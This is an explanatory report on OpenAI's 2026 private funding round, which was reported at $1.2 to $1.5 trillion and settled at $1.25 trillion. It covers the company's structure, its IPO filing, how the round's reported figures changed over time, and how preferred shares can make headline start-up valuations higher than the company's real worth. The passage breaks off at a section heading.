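# OpenAI's plan for a private funding round at a $1.5 trillion valuation

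## OpenAI, its earlier funding and its plan to go public

In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, was considering one more sale of shares to private investors before listing on a stock exchange. Investors had proposed valuing the company at about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion, according to newspaper reports that Dina (2026) compared in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI received the first money, $11 billion, in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

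### The company

OpenAI sells access to AI models. Consumers pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, companies buy versions for their staff, and software developers pay to build the models into their own programs. A separate tool, Codex, writes and edits software. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers (*OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*, 2026), so the great majority of users paid nothing. Businesses brought in more than 40% of revenue, and OpenAI expected that share to match the consumer share by the end of the year. An advertising test was earning at a rate of over $100 million a year after less than six weeks.

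OpenAI has repeatedly sold shares because the chips and data centres behind its products have so far cost more than the products have brought in. OpenAI and its competitors have been losing money, according to an Associated Press story from June that Fortune published as *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses people at many tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and on 28 October 2025 it announced a reorganisation of both. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time. It also owns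 part of the business, but its control comes from special voting rights, not the size of that stake. When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director except one also sat on the board of the business.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter, but it does not specify how much weight to give each. OpenAI describes the duty a little more strongly, as a requirement to advance its mission.

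The law is also lenient about how directors strike that balance. An informed director with no personal interest in a decision meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of the decision. The public-benefit provisions give members of the public no right to sue directors over the balance. Shareholders can sue, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A stock market listing would therefore let far smaller shareholders bring this kind of lawsuit, although the same lenient standard would apply in court.

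### How a private round differs from an IPO

In a funding round, a company raises money by selling new shares to chosen investors at one negotiated price. In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. A company can raise tens of billions of dollars either way, but the rules on who can buy and what the company must disclose are very different.

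Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Private sales usually rely on an exemption from registration. The most common exemption lets a company sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 other people, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin: Private Placements Under Regulation D*. Accredited investors are institutions and individuals who pass certain tests of income, wealth or expertise. Buyers in these private sales receive restricted shares, which they generally cannot resell for six months or a year unless the shares are registered.

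In a private placement, a company doesn't have to give accredited investors any particular documents. It must send the SEC a short notice within 15 days of the first sale, according to the SEC's *Private Placements*, but the notice doesn't include financial statements. The SEC's bulletin warns that buyers may therefore lack the information to judge whether the price is fair. This probably matters little to a firm about to invest $30 billion, because it can insist on seeing the company's accounts before it signs. It matters much more to small investors who follow that firm, and to outsiders trying to understand a valuation reported in the news.

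In a private round, the company negotiates the price with one or a few lead investors. The other investors generally can't negotiate it, and anyone who thinks it is too high can do little except stay out. In an IPO, investment banks take the company's managers on a "road show" to meet large investors, collect orders, and agree an offer price with the company based on those orders. That price applies only until trading opens. After that, anyone with a brokerage account can buy or sell the shares, including people who want to bet that they will fall.

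OpenAI has made this distinction somewhat less clear. In its March 2026 round, it raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks, which it had never done before. It also announced that several exchange-traded funds run by the investment firm ARK would hold its shares. Members of the public who buy into those funds acquire a small indirect interest in OpenAI, but don't get to see the accounts that a listed company would have to publish.

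Those accounts first appear in the registration statement for an IPO, a long document called Form S-1 that sets out the company's finances, risks and main shareholders. Companies once had to file this document publicly, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations*. Competitors could then read the figures, and everyone would know if the company later abandoned the IPO. A 2012 law let smaller companies submit a draft for the SEC's staff to review in private, and in 2017 the SEC extended this to every company planning an IPO, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities*. Such a submission is known as a confidential filing. If the IPO goes ahead, the company must publish the statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration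 Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. A company that drops the plan before that point need not publish them.

### Earlier valuations

Since early 2025 investors have put four successive figures on OpenAI. Two of them belong to the same round.

| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Funding round led by SoftBank | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Sale of existing shares by current and former employees | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
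| February to March 2026 | Funding round led by several investors | $122 billion | $730 billion without the new money, $852 billion with it |

The October 2025 deal was a secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sold their shares to investors and OpenAI received no money. According to *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025), the buyers were the investment firms Thrive Capital and Dragoneer, the asset manager T. Rowe Price, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. Large start-ups arrange such sales so that staff can turn shares into cash without leaving. OpenAI had a pressing reason to do so because Meta was offering AI researchers pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

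OpenAI had allowed its staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock, and they sold about two thirds of that. A person familiar with the deal suggested to Ghaffary that the shortfall could be a sign of employees' confidence in the company. It may have been, since people who expect a share to rise do hold on to it, and in this case they would have been right. But the shortfall could also have occurred because buyers wanted no more at that price, and the person who offered the more flattering explanation was close to the deal. Ghaffary also points out that the valuation in a secondary sale is separate from the one a company and its investors set in a new round. The $500 billion figure is better read as the price at which some employees were willing to sell some of their stock.

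The next round was much larger. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. Other investors joined over the following month, and OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with a total of $122 billion. It now gave its valuation as $852 billion, which is the February figure plus the $122 billion raised.

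Three companies supplied about 90% of the round. The remaining $12 billion or so came from Microsoft, an OpenAI investor since 2019, and many financial firms. SoftBank co-led the round with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, the private equity firm TPG and funds that T. Rowe Price advises. Other investors included BlackRock, Blackstone, Fidelity, Sequoia Capital, Temasek and Thrive Capital.

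According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), not all of the "committed capital" OpenAI spoke of had arrived, and $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

Amazon and Nvidia are also suppliers to OpenAI, which rents computing capacity from Amazon and runs most of its models on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI announced further deals with both companies on the same day as their investments. A supplier that expects to earn back part of its investment in sales can afford to pay more for the shares than a pension fund could, so the price Amazon and Nvidia accepted is rather weak evidence of what OpenAI was worth to anyone else. The financial firms' investment is better evidence, because they had no chips to sell and the two valuations imply that they paid the same price, although they put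 in far less money.

### The IPO plan up to June 2026

Reuters reported in October 2025, at about the time of OpenAI's reorganisation, that the company was preparing an IPO that could value it at up to about $1 trillion. The report, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Setting Stage For IPO That Can Give $1 Trillion Valuation*, cited three people familiar with the matter. Some of them said that OpenAI might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026 and had considered raising $60 billion at the low end. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027. The sources cautioned that the talks were early and that the figures and timing could change.

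Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that autumn that an IPO was the "most likely path" for OpenAI, given its size and need for capital. The reorganisation had removed an obstacle to an IPO by giving every shareholder the same ordinary kind of stock. The remaining obstacle was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with Altman. Musk wanted to undo the conversion to a for-profit business and remove Altman from the leadership. In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

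Friar told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue as a listed company would have to. She said the company wanted to be prepared because public markets are much larger than private ones. A listing also lends credibility, she said, because "people are checking your balance sheet" and the SEC supervises the company. She would not give a date for the listing.

The filing came slightly ahead of the schedule Reuters had described. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had recently submitted a draft. It said it was making this public only because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. The filing gave it the option of going public sooner if that turned out to be best.

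Two other companies had moved toward an IPO before OpenAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was presenting itself to investors as an AI business, had already begun its road show. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude and OpenAI's closest rival, had disclosed on 1 June that it planned an IPO. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion in its planned offering and Anthropic at $965 billion in a private round the month before. OpenAI, at $852 billion, was the least valuable of the three, though a year earlier it had been well ahead of Anthropic.

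Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, called this a "precarious moment" for OpenAI to file. He thought ChatGPT was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, but that OpenAI had few other places to find the capital it needed. His point about capital is open to doubt, because OpenAI had just obtained commitments of $122 billion from private investors, about twice the minimum it had earlier considered raising in an IPO. However, Amazon had tied much of its contribution to a possible listing, so even the private funding depended partly on the public market.

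As of June, OpenAI had submitted a draft filing to the regulator but had no date for going public. Outsiders could not read the accounts in the draft. The company had said in March that its revenue was $2 billion a month, but it had not disclosed its losses or said when it expected to make a profit.

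## The funding round from first talks to money received

Between mid-September and early December 2026, the press reported four valuations for OpenAI's new round ($1.2, $1.25, $1.4 and $1.5 trillion) and four funding amounts ($11, $15, $20 and $30 billion). Most of these figures are compatible because they belong to different stages of one deal. In a headline, "OpenAI's valuation" can mean an investor's opening offer, the valuation the company hopes for, or a price somebody has paid.

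### The stages of a round

A funding round starts when the company tells investors that it wants money, or investors tell the company that they would like to invest. Neither side has committed yet, and any valuation mentioned at this point is an opening bid. The company usually has an asking price in mind, the valuation at which it would be glad to sell shares. It may tell a few investors that number or only its own advisers.

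If the company decides to go ahead, it sets a target amount and price and takes the proposal to a larger group of investors, who reply with the sums they expect to put in. Reporters often call these sums commitments, but an investor can still reduce its sum or withdraw before signing.

A funding round usually involves two signings. A lead investor first signs a brief term sheet, most of which isn't legally binding. Later, all the investors sign a binding purchase agreement, which can still carry conditions, like the ones Amazon attached to $35 billion of its investment in the previous round.

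Investors pay at a close, when they send the money and receive their shares. A company in a hurry holds a first close with the investors who are ready, then keeps selling shares, normally at the same price, until a final close ends the round. The price is fairly certain after the first close because some investors have paid it, but the total raised remains uncertain until the final close.

### The September reports

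On 12 September Altman told the magazine Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", which left open how OpenAI would pay for its computing in the meantime. On 15 September the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI had held early talks with large investors about a funding round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. The investors had started the talks, according to Dina's comparison of the first reports. The FT said the figure could change over the coming months. OpenAI declined to comment.

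Bloomberg reported a similar figure the same day, over $1.2 trillion. One person familiar with the talks said that any decision would depend on when OpenAI went public. Another said that the extra money could let the company delay its listing by one or two quarters. The money could also pay for acquisitions, on which OpenAI had already spent billions. That week, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* also described early talks at "$1.2 trillion or more".

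The agreement among three newsrooms is decent evidence that investors were discussing $1.2 trillion, but it is weaker than three independent confirmations. Few people know about a deal this early, so all three newsrooms may have spoken to the same people.

The $1.5 trillion figure comes from a New York Times report on 16 September. The newspaper's sources said that investors had proposed a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it should get at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI pointed to growing demand for Codex and to its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to justify the higher figure. The sources stressed that OpenAI had decided nothing and that its plans might change. No later report mentions an investor agreeing to the $1.5 trillion valuation.

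Bloomberg first reported an amount for the round on 29 September. OpenAI was aiming to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to the version of the story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Bloomberg's sources still called the discussions early and liable to change, and one said that investors were leading the demand for the round. Altman told Bloomberg's television channel the same day that he believed investors would be "patient" about the IPO, but OpenAI declined to comment on the fundraising.

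Later accounts disagree about whether OpenAI started at $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. Two investors told Reuters in November that the company had initially sought $1.5 trillion. In December, the FT put the September goal at $1.4 trillion or more. The new money doesn't explain the difference, since adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives only $1.43 trillion. OpenAI most likely hoped for $1.5 trillion when investors approached it in mid-September, and had lowered its target to $1.4 trillion by the time it presented a formal proposal. But it may have proposed the higher valuation to a few investors first, in which case Reuters's sources were describing a real offer that those investors turned down.

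A copy of Bloomberg's earlier story has "over 1.5 trillion valuation" in its web address, so it can look as if Bloomberg had confirmed OpenAI's asking price of US$1.5 trillion a day before the New York Times published it. The copy almost certainly gave the investors' offer of US$1.2 trillion in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times links to it in an article of 30 September, and in Singapore, where that newspaper is based, a plain dollar sign can mean Singapore dollars. The article itself correctly gives the valuation in Bloomberg's story as $1.2 trillion, and Bloomberg's own address for the story also has 1.2 trillion. The article converts US$30 billion into S$38.4 billion, and at that rate of 1.28, US$1.2 trillion is about S$1.54 trillion.

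### The price and the target fall in October

In the following weeks OpenAI talked to several funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including MGX, and to the asset manager BlackRock, Bloomberg reported. On Thursday 22 October the business channel CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, again excluding the new money, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). UAE investors and Coatue, an American investment firm, were leading the round, though Bloomberg reported only that Coatue was in talks to co-lead it.

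The FT reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation by $150 billion, to $1.25 trillion, because some investors had pushed back on $1.4 trillion. It cited documents it had seen, which was unusual in the coverage of the round. Documents are harder to slant than a remark to a reporter, so the $1.25 trillion figure was better supported than any of the September figures, even before anyone had invested at that valuation.

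The valuation was also much closer to the investors' opening position than to OpenAI's. The two sides began $300 billion apart, and OpenAI won $50 billion of that, or one sixth. The reports don't specify whether the investors' $1.2 trillion included the new money. If it included $30 billion, OpenAI won closer to a quarter of the gap.

Accounts differ on who those first investors were. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the UAE investors were believed to have approached OpenAI in September. A Chinese summary of the same CNBC report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), refers only to "investors" who made a proposal that month. Wheatley may be right, but he may also have guessed from who was leading the round five weeks later.

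OpenAI told investors on 22 October that it wanted them to sign by the end of the following week, with the final size of the round still undecided. The deadline, Friday 30 October, came at the end of a bad week for technology shares. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on the Thursday after it published its results. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 2.9% on the Friday and ended 7.8% below its record close of 6 October.

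That Friday the FT reported that OpenAI had cut its target by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during the sell-off. The first close would probably bring in less than that. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the money raised at less than half of the original $30 billion target, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026).

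Eight days earlier, OpenAI was reported to be "close" to raising up to $30 billion. Both reports could have been accurate. The larger figure presumably counted what investors had indicated they would buy, which they can withdraw without penalty when markets fall. The wording had also softened before the worst of the sell-off, from "at least" $30 billion according to Bloomberg's sources in September to "up to" $30 billion according to CNBC's on 22 October, a change few headlines reflected.

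OpenAI also wanted to close the round before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, Reuters reported. Anthropic made its IPO filing public on Monday 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline. Investors could now compare OpenAI's private terms with those of a competitor that had published its accounts and whose shares would soon trade. In August, Friar had told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first: "That's OK, we are running our own race." Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, set that remark against the shortfall. The comparison is fair as far as fundraising goes, because the two companies were competing for similar investors.

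### The first tranche and the attempt to complete the round

On Friday 6 November, investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's sources (summarised in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). One Reuters source gave the same amount. This first tranche was 55% of the reduced target of $20 billion and 37% of the original target. OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more, which would complete the reduced target. A Chinese news flash published a few hours earlier had also described a plan to raise up to $20 billion in two parts and finish the round within weeks (钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*).

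Friar is the only person who has discussed the round's progress under her own name. She told CNBC on 6 November that it was still open. She also said that its valuation was almost one and a half times that of the March round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). OpenAI's March valuation, including the money raised, was $852 billion. $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times that, while $1.2 trillion would be 1.41 times and $1.4 trillion 1.64 times. Only $1.25 trillion fits her description well, so OpenAI's finance chief has in effect confirmed the price that anonymous sources had given.

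The amount is less certain. On 12 November CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to a post on X that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The one-line post doesn't break down the total. The extra $4 billion may have been cash from a second group of investors or signed commitments that had not yet been paid. In its commentary, 24/7 Wall St. wrongly treated the round as closed.

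Nearly three weeks later, on 1 December, the FT still put the money secured in the first close at about $11 billion. It had spoken to six people familiar with the fundraising and reported that OpenAI was struggling to sell the rest, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

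The adviser's remark matters because OpenAI had planned to sell shares to wealthy individuals after the first close, at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. One adviser's clients are a small sample, and others may have been keener. But individuals had put over $3 billion into the March round through banks, and if they stayed away this time, OpenAI would lose a source of money it had only just gained.

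The FT's sources gave several reasons for investors' reluctance. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) lists the price first and OpenAI's ability to raise cash second. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors also complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending its cash too quickly. It adds that they still remembered a large downward correction to its revenue figures in September. Until then, OpenAI had usually raised more than it sought in the four years since it released ChatGPT.

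An investor who owned shares in both companies told the FT that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Anthropic sold its shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of closer to $2 trillion. Private investors tend to judge a price by what they expect public investors to pay later. Many of them regarded Anthropic as the stronger company, so if public investors would pay only $1.5 trillion for it, a price of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI left less room for profit than it had seemed to in September.

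Landymore points out in OpenAI's defence that the whole industry was in a downturn, and another investor told the FT that the "air has come out of the bubble". The downturn explains only part of OpenAI's difficulty, because Anthropic raised $81 billion in the same weeks. However, Anthropic's buyers could read audited accounts and sell their shares on an exchange, while OpenAI's new shareholders will have to wait for a listing with no fixed date. Investors preferred Anthropic, but we can't tell from the two fundraisings how much of that preference was for its business and how much was for shares they could easily sell.

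### Where the round stands and who has invested

As of early December, OpenAI has received at least $11 billion, and perhaps $15 billion, toward a target of up to $20 billion. Investors have paid the round's price, but the round has no final size and nobody has reported a final close.

| Date (2026) | Valuation | Amount | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | About $1.2 trillion | None given | Approach by investors | FT, in Dina |
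| 16 September | At least $1.5 trillion | None given | OpenAI's asking price | New York Times, in Dina |
| 29 September | About $1.4 trillion | At least $30 billion | Target | Bloomberg, in The Straits Times |
| 22 October | $1.25 trillion | Up to $30 billion | Reduced price, signatures due in a week | CNBC, in Dina |
| 30 October | $1.25 trillion | About $20 billion | Reduced target, signing deadline | FT, in Dina |
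| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | First tranche received | Reuters; Bloomberg, in Deutscher |
| 12 November | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion | Reported total, unclear whether all paid | CNBC, in 24/7 Wall St. |
| 1 December | $1.25 trillion | Up to $20 billion, about $11 billion of it secured | Still open, deadline extended | FT, in Faisal |

Only SoftBank and MGX have been reported as taking part in the first tranche. Reuters got their names from two investors, while Bloomberg's sources named nobody. The FT reported at the end of October that Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm, also planned to invest, but the market was falling and they may have dropped out by the signing deadline. Deutscher speculates that Microsoft may have taken part because it had joined earlier rounds. BlackRock was in talks in October, but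 there has been no report since then that it invested.

The amounts are even less clear. 钛媒体, citing an earlier report it did not name, reported that a group of UAE investors including MGX expected to be the largest backer, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing several hundred million. If these figures are right, SoftBank and Coatue together supplied less than $2 billion of the first tranche, and at least $9 billion came from the UAE group and others whose contributions are unknown.

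SoftBank would contribute far less than the $30 billion it promised OpenAI in February. Even $900 million would be only 3% of that. SoftBank may have little left to spend after that promise, or may not want a larger part of its money in one company, so the smaller amount doesn't necessarily mean it had lost confidence. But OpenAI couldn't count on its biggest earlier backers to fill this round. Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied $80 billion between them in February, aren't among the reported participants.

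The UAE investors may have had a reason to buy besides the return on the shares. The FT reported that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, and one source told CNBC about talks on such an arrangement. If companies connected to the investors own that capacity, they could also earn rent from OpenAI. The price the investors accepted would then be weaker evidence of OpenAI's value, as with Amazon and Nvidia in the previous round. Nobody has reported who would own the data centres or what OpenAI would pay.

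### What anonymous sources gain from a published figure

Apart from Friar's remarks and the documents the FT saw in October, almost everything known about this round comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources wanted anonymity because the information wasn't public, and CNBC's because the details of the deal were confidential. These reasons are common and reasonable, but readers can't tell whether a figure came from the company, a buyer, or someone who had decided not to buy, all of whom want different things from the coverage.

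OpenAI, or anyone speaking for it, benefits when a high figure is reported early. Once a newspaper has printed $1.5 trillion, an offer of $1.2 trillion looks like a discount, and investors who might have opened lower have a new starting point. Leaks also reach investors the company hasn't called. American law restricts public advertising of many private share sales, so a company can't always announce a price and invite offers, but the press can still spread the news. Saying "no decisions have been made" protects the company if investors reject the price, because it never officially asked for that price.

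The repeated claim that investors started the talks also helps OpenAI, because a company that investors pursue seems less short of cash than one that goes looking for money. The claim may well be true, since the FT, the New York Times and CNBC all reported it, but it describes September. By December, according to the adviser cited by the FT, OpenAI was pressing its existing shareholders to buy, so calling the round investor-led is out of date.

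Investors who are about to buy have the opposite interest. Buyers who read that others are "pushing back" learn that the price is negotiable, and a report of reduced commitments suggests that waiting might lower it further. After the deal, the same investors look shrewd if the public believes that OpenAI first wanted $1.5 trillion, and the source for that starting price is two investors. Existing shareholders who buy more want a low price for their new shares, but a higher price raises the reported value of the shares they already own.

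People who stayed out of the round have their own reasons to talk. An adviser whose clients all declined, or a fund that preferred Anthropic, looks wiser if the round struggles. The investor who called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO owned shares in both companies, so they had less reason than most to disparage either one. That makes the comment a bit more credible than an outsider's would be. All of these motives are inferences from who stood to gain. No outlet revealed which side its sources were on, and some people talk to reporters because they like having inside information.

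The early reports were accurate about the price but much less accurate about the amount raised. The FT's first figure of $1.2 trillion was within 4% of what investors paid seven weeks later, and the New York Times's $1.5 trillion was also accurate if read as what OpenAI wanted. But the first close raised $11 billion, compared with the "at least $30 billion" reported earlier, and CNBC had reported only two weeks before the close that OpenAI was near $30 billion. This difference is to be expected, because a handful of people negotiate the price and know where it stands, while the total depends on dozens of separate decisions that the sources can't foresee.

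The number of articles about the round doesn't help in judging such reports, because most articles repeat the work of five or six newsrooms, sometimes with new mistakes. Deutscher's article at one point gives the valuation as $1.25 billion, a thousandth of the real figure. The News International says OpenAI failed to "meet demand" in September, which suggests that investors wanted more shares than the company could sell, but the FT had reported that investors wanted too few.

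## What a private valuation measures

OpenAI and its investors agreed on the price of one new share, and the $1.25 trillion valuation is that price times the total number of shares. Investors call this total the fully diluted share count, and it includes some shares that don't exist yet. It normally counts ordinary shares, preferred shares as if their owners had exchanged them for ordinary ones, employees' stock options, and a reserve of options for future grants.

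*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. Its fully diluted share count was 388 million, including 19 million options it hadn't granted, and 388 million shares at $15.46 each come to $6 billion. Newspapers reported that figure as Square's worth, though the new investors had paid a fortieth of it.

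### Before and after the new money

A pre-money valuation leaves out the money a round brings in, and a post-money valuation includes it. Two formulas connect them to the part of the company that the new investors get:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that OpenAI had 7.3 billion shares at the start of 2026. Its pre-money valuation of $730 billion then meant $100 a share. The $122 billion bought 1.22 billion new shares, which brought the total to 8.52 billion and the valuation to $852 billion. The share price stayed at $100, and the valuation rose only because the company had $122 billion more in cash and investors' promises.

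A valuation of $1.5 trillion is therefore a rise of 105% if you start from $730 billion and 76% if you start from $852 billion. For anyone who wants to know how much a share had gained, 76% is the right figure. With 8.52 billion shares, a pre-money valuation of $1.5 trillion means $176 a share, compared with $100 in March. The 105% figure treats the money that investors put in as if it were growth. At $1.25 trillion a share would cost $147, a rise of 47%. (All this assumes that the number of shares has stayed about the same since March.)

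The same formulas give the part of OpenAI that each version of the round would sell:

| Pre-money valuation | New money | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (March) | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $1.53 trillion | 2.0% |
| $1.4 trillion | $30 billion | $1.43 trillion | 2.1% |
| $1.25 trillion | $20 billion | $1.27 trillion | 1.6% |
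| $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | $1.261 trillion | 0.9% |

When a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which investors call dilution. Someone who owned 10% of OpenAI before it raised $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion pre-money valuation would own 9.79% afterwards. Their shares would still be worth $140 billion at the round's price, because the company would have $30 billion more in cash.

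In a round this small, the price hardly affects dilution. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would give up 1.3% of the company at a $1.5 trillion valuation and 1.6% at $1.25 trillion. The difference is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, worth about $3 billion. OpenAI had other reasons to want the higher price, such as its effect on the value of employees' shares.

The $1.25 trillion is almost certainly a pre-money figure. CNBC's sources described it that way in October, according to Dina and 凤凰网, and the $1.4 trillion it replaced was also pre-money. Reuters didn't specify which kind it was when it reported the first payment. Friar's comparison with March fits either kind, because $1.25 trillion and $1.27 trillion are both almost one and a half times $852 billion.

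On 19 October Reuters reported that the valuation then under discussion was "above $1.4 trillion", according to EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026). That figure may be the same $1.4 trillion plus the $30 billion.

It isn't clear whether the $1.5 trillion valuation OpenAI wanted included the new money, but the difference is small. If it included $30 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation would have been $1.47 trillion and the share price would have risen 73%.

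### Why preferred shares can inflate the headline

The multiplication assumes that every share is worth as much as the newest one. In most start-ups that isn't so, because investors buy preferred shares while founders and employees own ordinary ones. If another company buys the start-up, or it closes down, owners of standard preferred shares have a choice. They can convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the proceeds, or they can take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders get anything. If they invested I at a post-money valuation of P, and the company fetches X, they receive

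max{ (I ÷ P) × X, min(I, X) }

They get their percentage of the proceeds or their money back, whichever is more. If there isn't enough to repay them, they get all the proceeds.

A hypothetical start-up with 90 million ordinary shares sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each, raising $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Interest rates are zero, and another company will later buy the start-up for either $1.5 billion or $50 million, with equal probability.

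| | Sale for $1.5 billion | Sale for $50 million | Average | Average per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares (10 million) | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million | $10.00 |
| Ordinary shares (90 million) | $1,350 million | $0 | $675 million | $7.50 |
| Whole company | $1,500 million | $50 million | $775 million | $7.75 |

The investors paid a fair price, since their shares are worth $10 on average. But the company is worth $775 million, so the headline valuation of $1 billion is 29% too high. The error comes from applying the $10 price to 90 million ordinary shares that are worth only $7.50 each.

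Gornall and Strebulaev measured this gap in 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took each share class's rights from the charters the companies had filed, then built a pricing model like those used for stock options. They assumed that a company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, until the company goes public, finds a buyer or fails, on average four years later. For each possible ending, the model calculates what every class receives under the charter. The researchers then solved for the company value at which the newest investors' expected payout, discounted to the present, equals what those investors paid.

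The 2020 journal version of *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* found that headline valuations were on average 48% above the companies' estimated value. (The 2017 working paper put the average at 50%.) A 48% gap means that a company is worth about a third less than its headline valuation. The headline price exceeded the value of an ordinary share by 56%, and 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion by the paper's final estimates.

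The gaps in the working paper ranged from 5% to 250%, with a median of 37%, depending mostly on the terms the newest investors had negotiated. Some had a guaranteed return in an IPO, some could block an IPO at a low price, and some had the right to be paid before all other shareholders. The reserve of ungranted options also contributed to the gaps. The researchers assumed it was 5% of all shares, and without it the median gap was 30%.

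Square had one of the largest gaps. Its value under the model was $2.2 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $6 billion. It went public 13 months later at $9 a share, which made it worth about $2.7 billion before counting the money raised in the IPO. Investors who had paid $15.46 a share had been guaranteed a 20% return in an IPO, so Square gave them an extra $93 million worth of shares. Square is only one case, and some of its value may have disappeared in those 13 months. But among the 44 companies in the sample that had gone public, found a buyer or failed by August 2017, those with the worst outcomes tended to have had the largest gaps.

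The model assumes that the newest investors paid exactly what their own shares were worth, and corrects only for the difference between those shares and everyone else's. If those investors were too optimistic about the business, the company is worth even less than the model's figure.

### What automatic conversion changes

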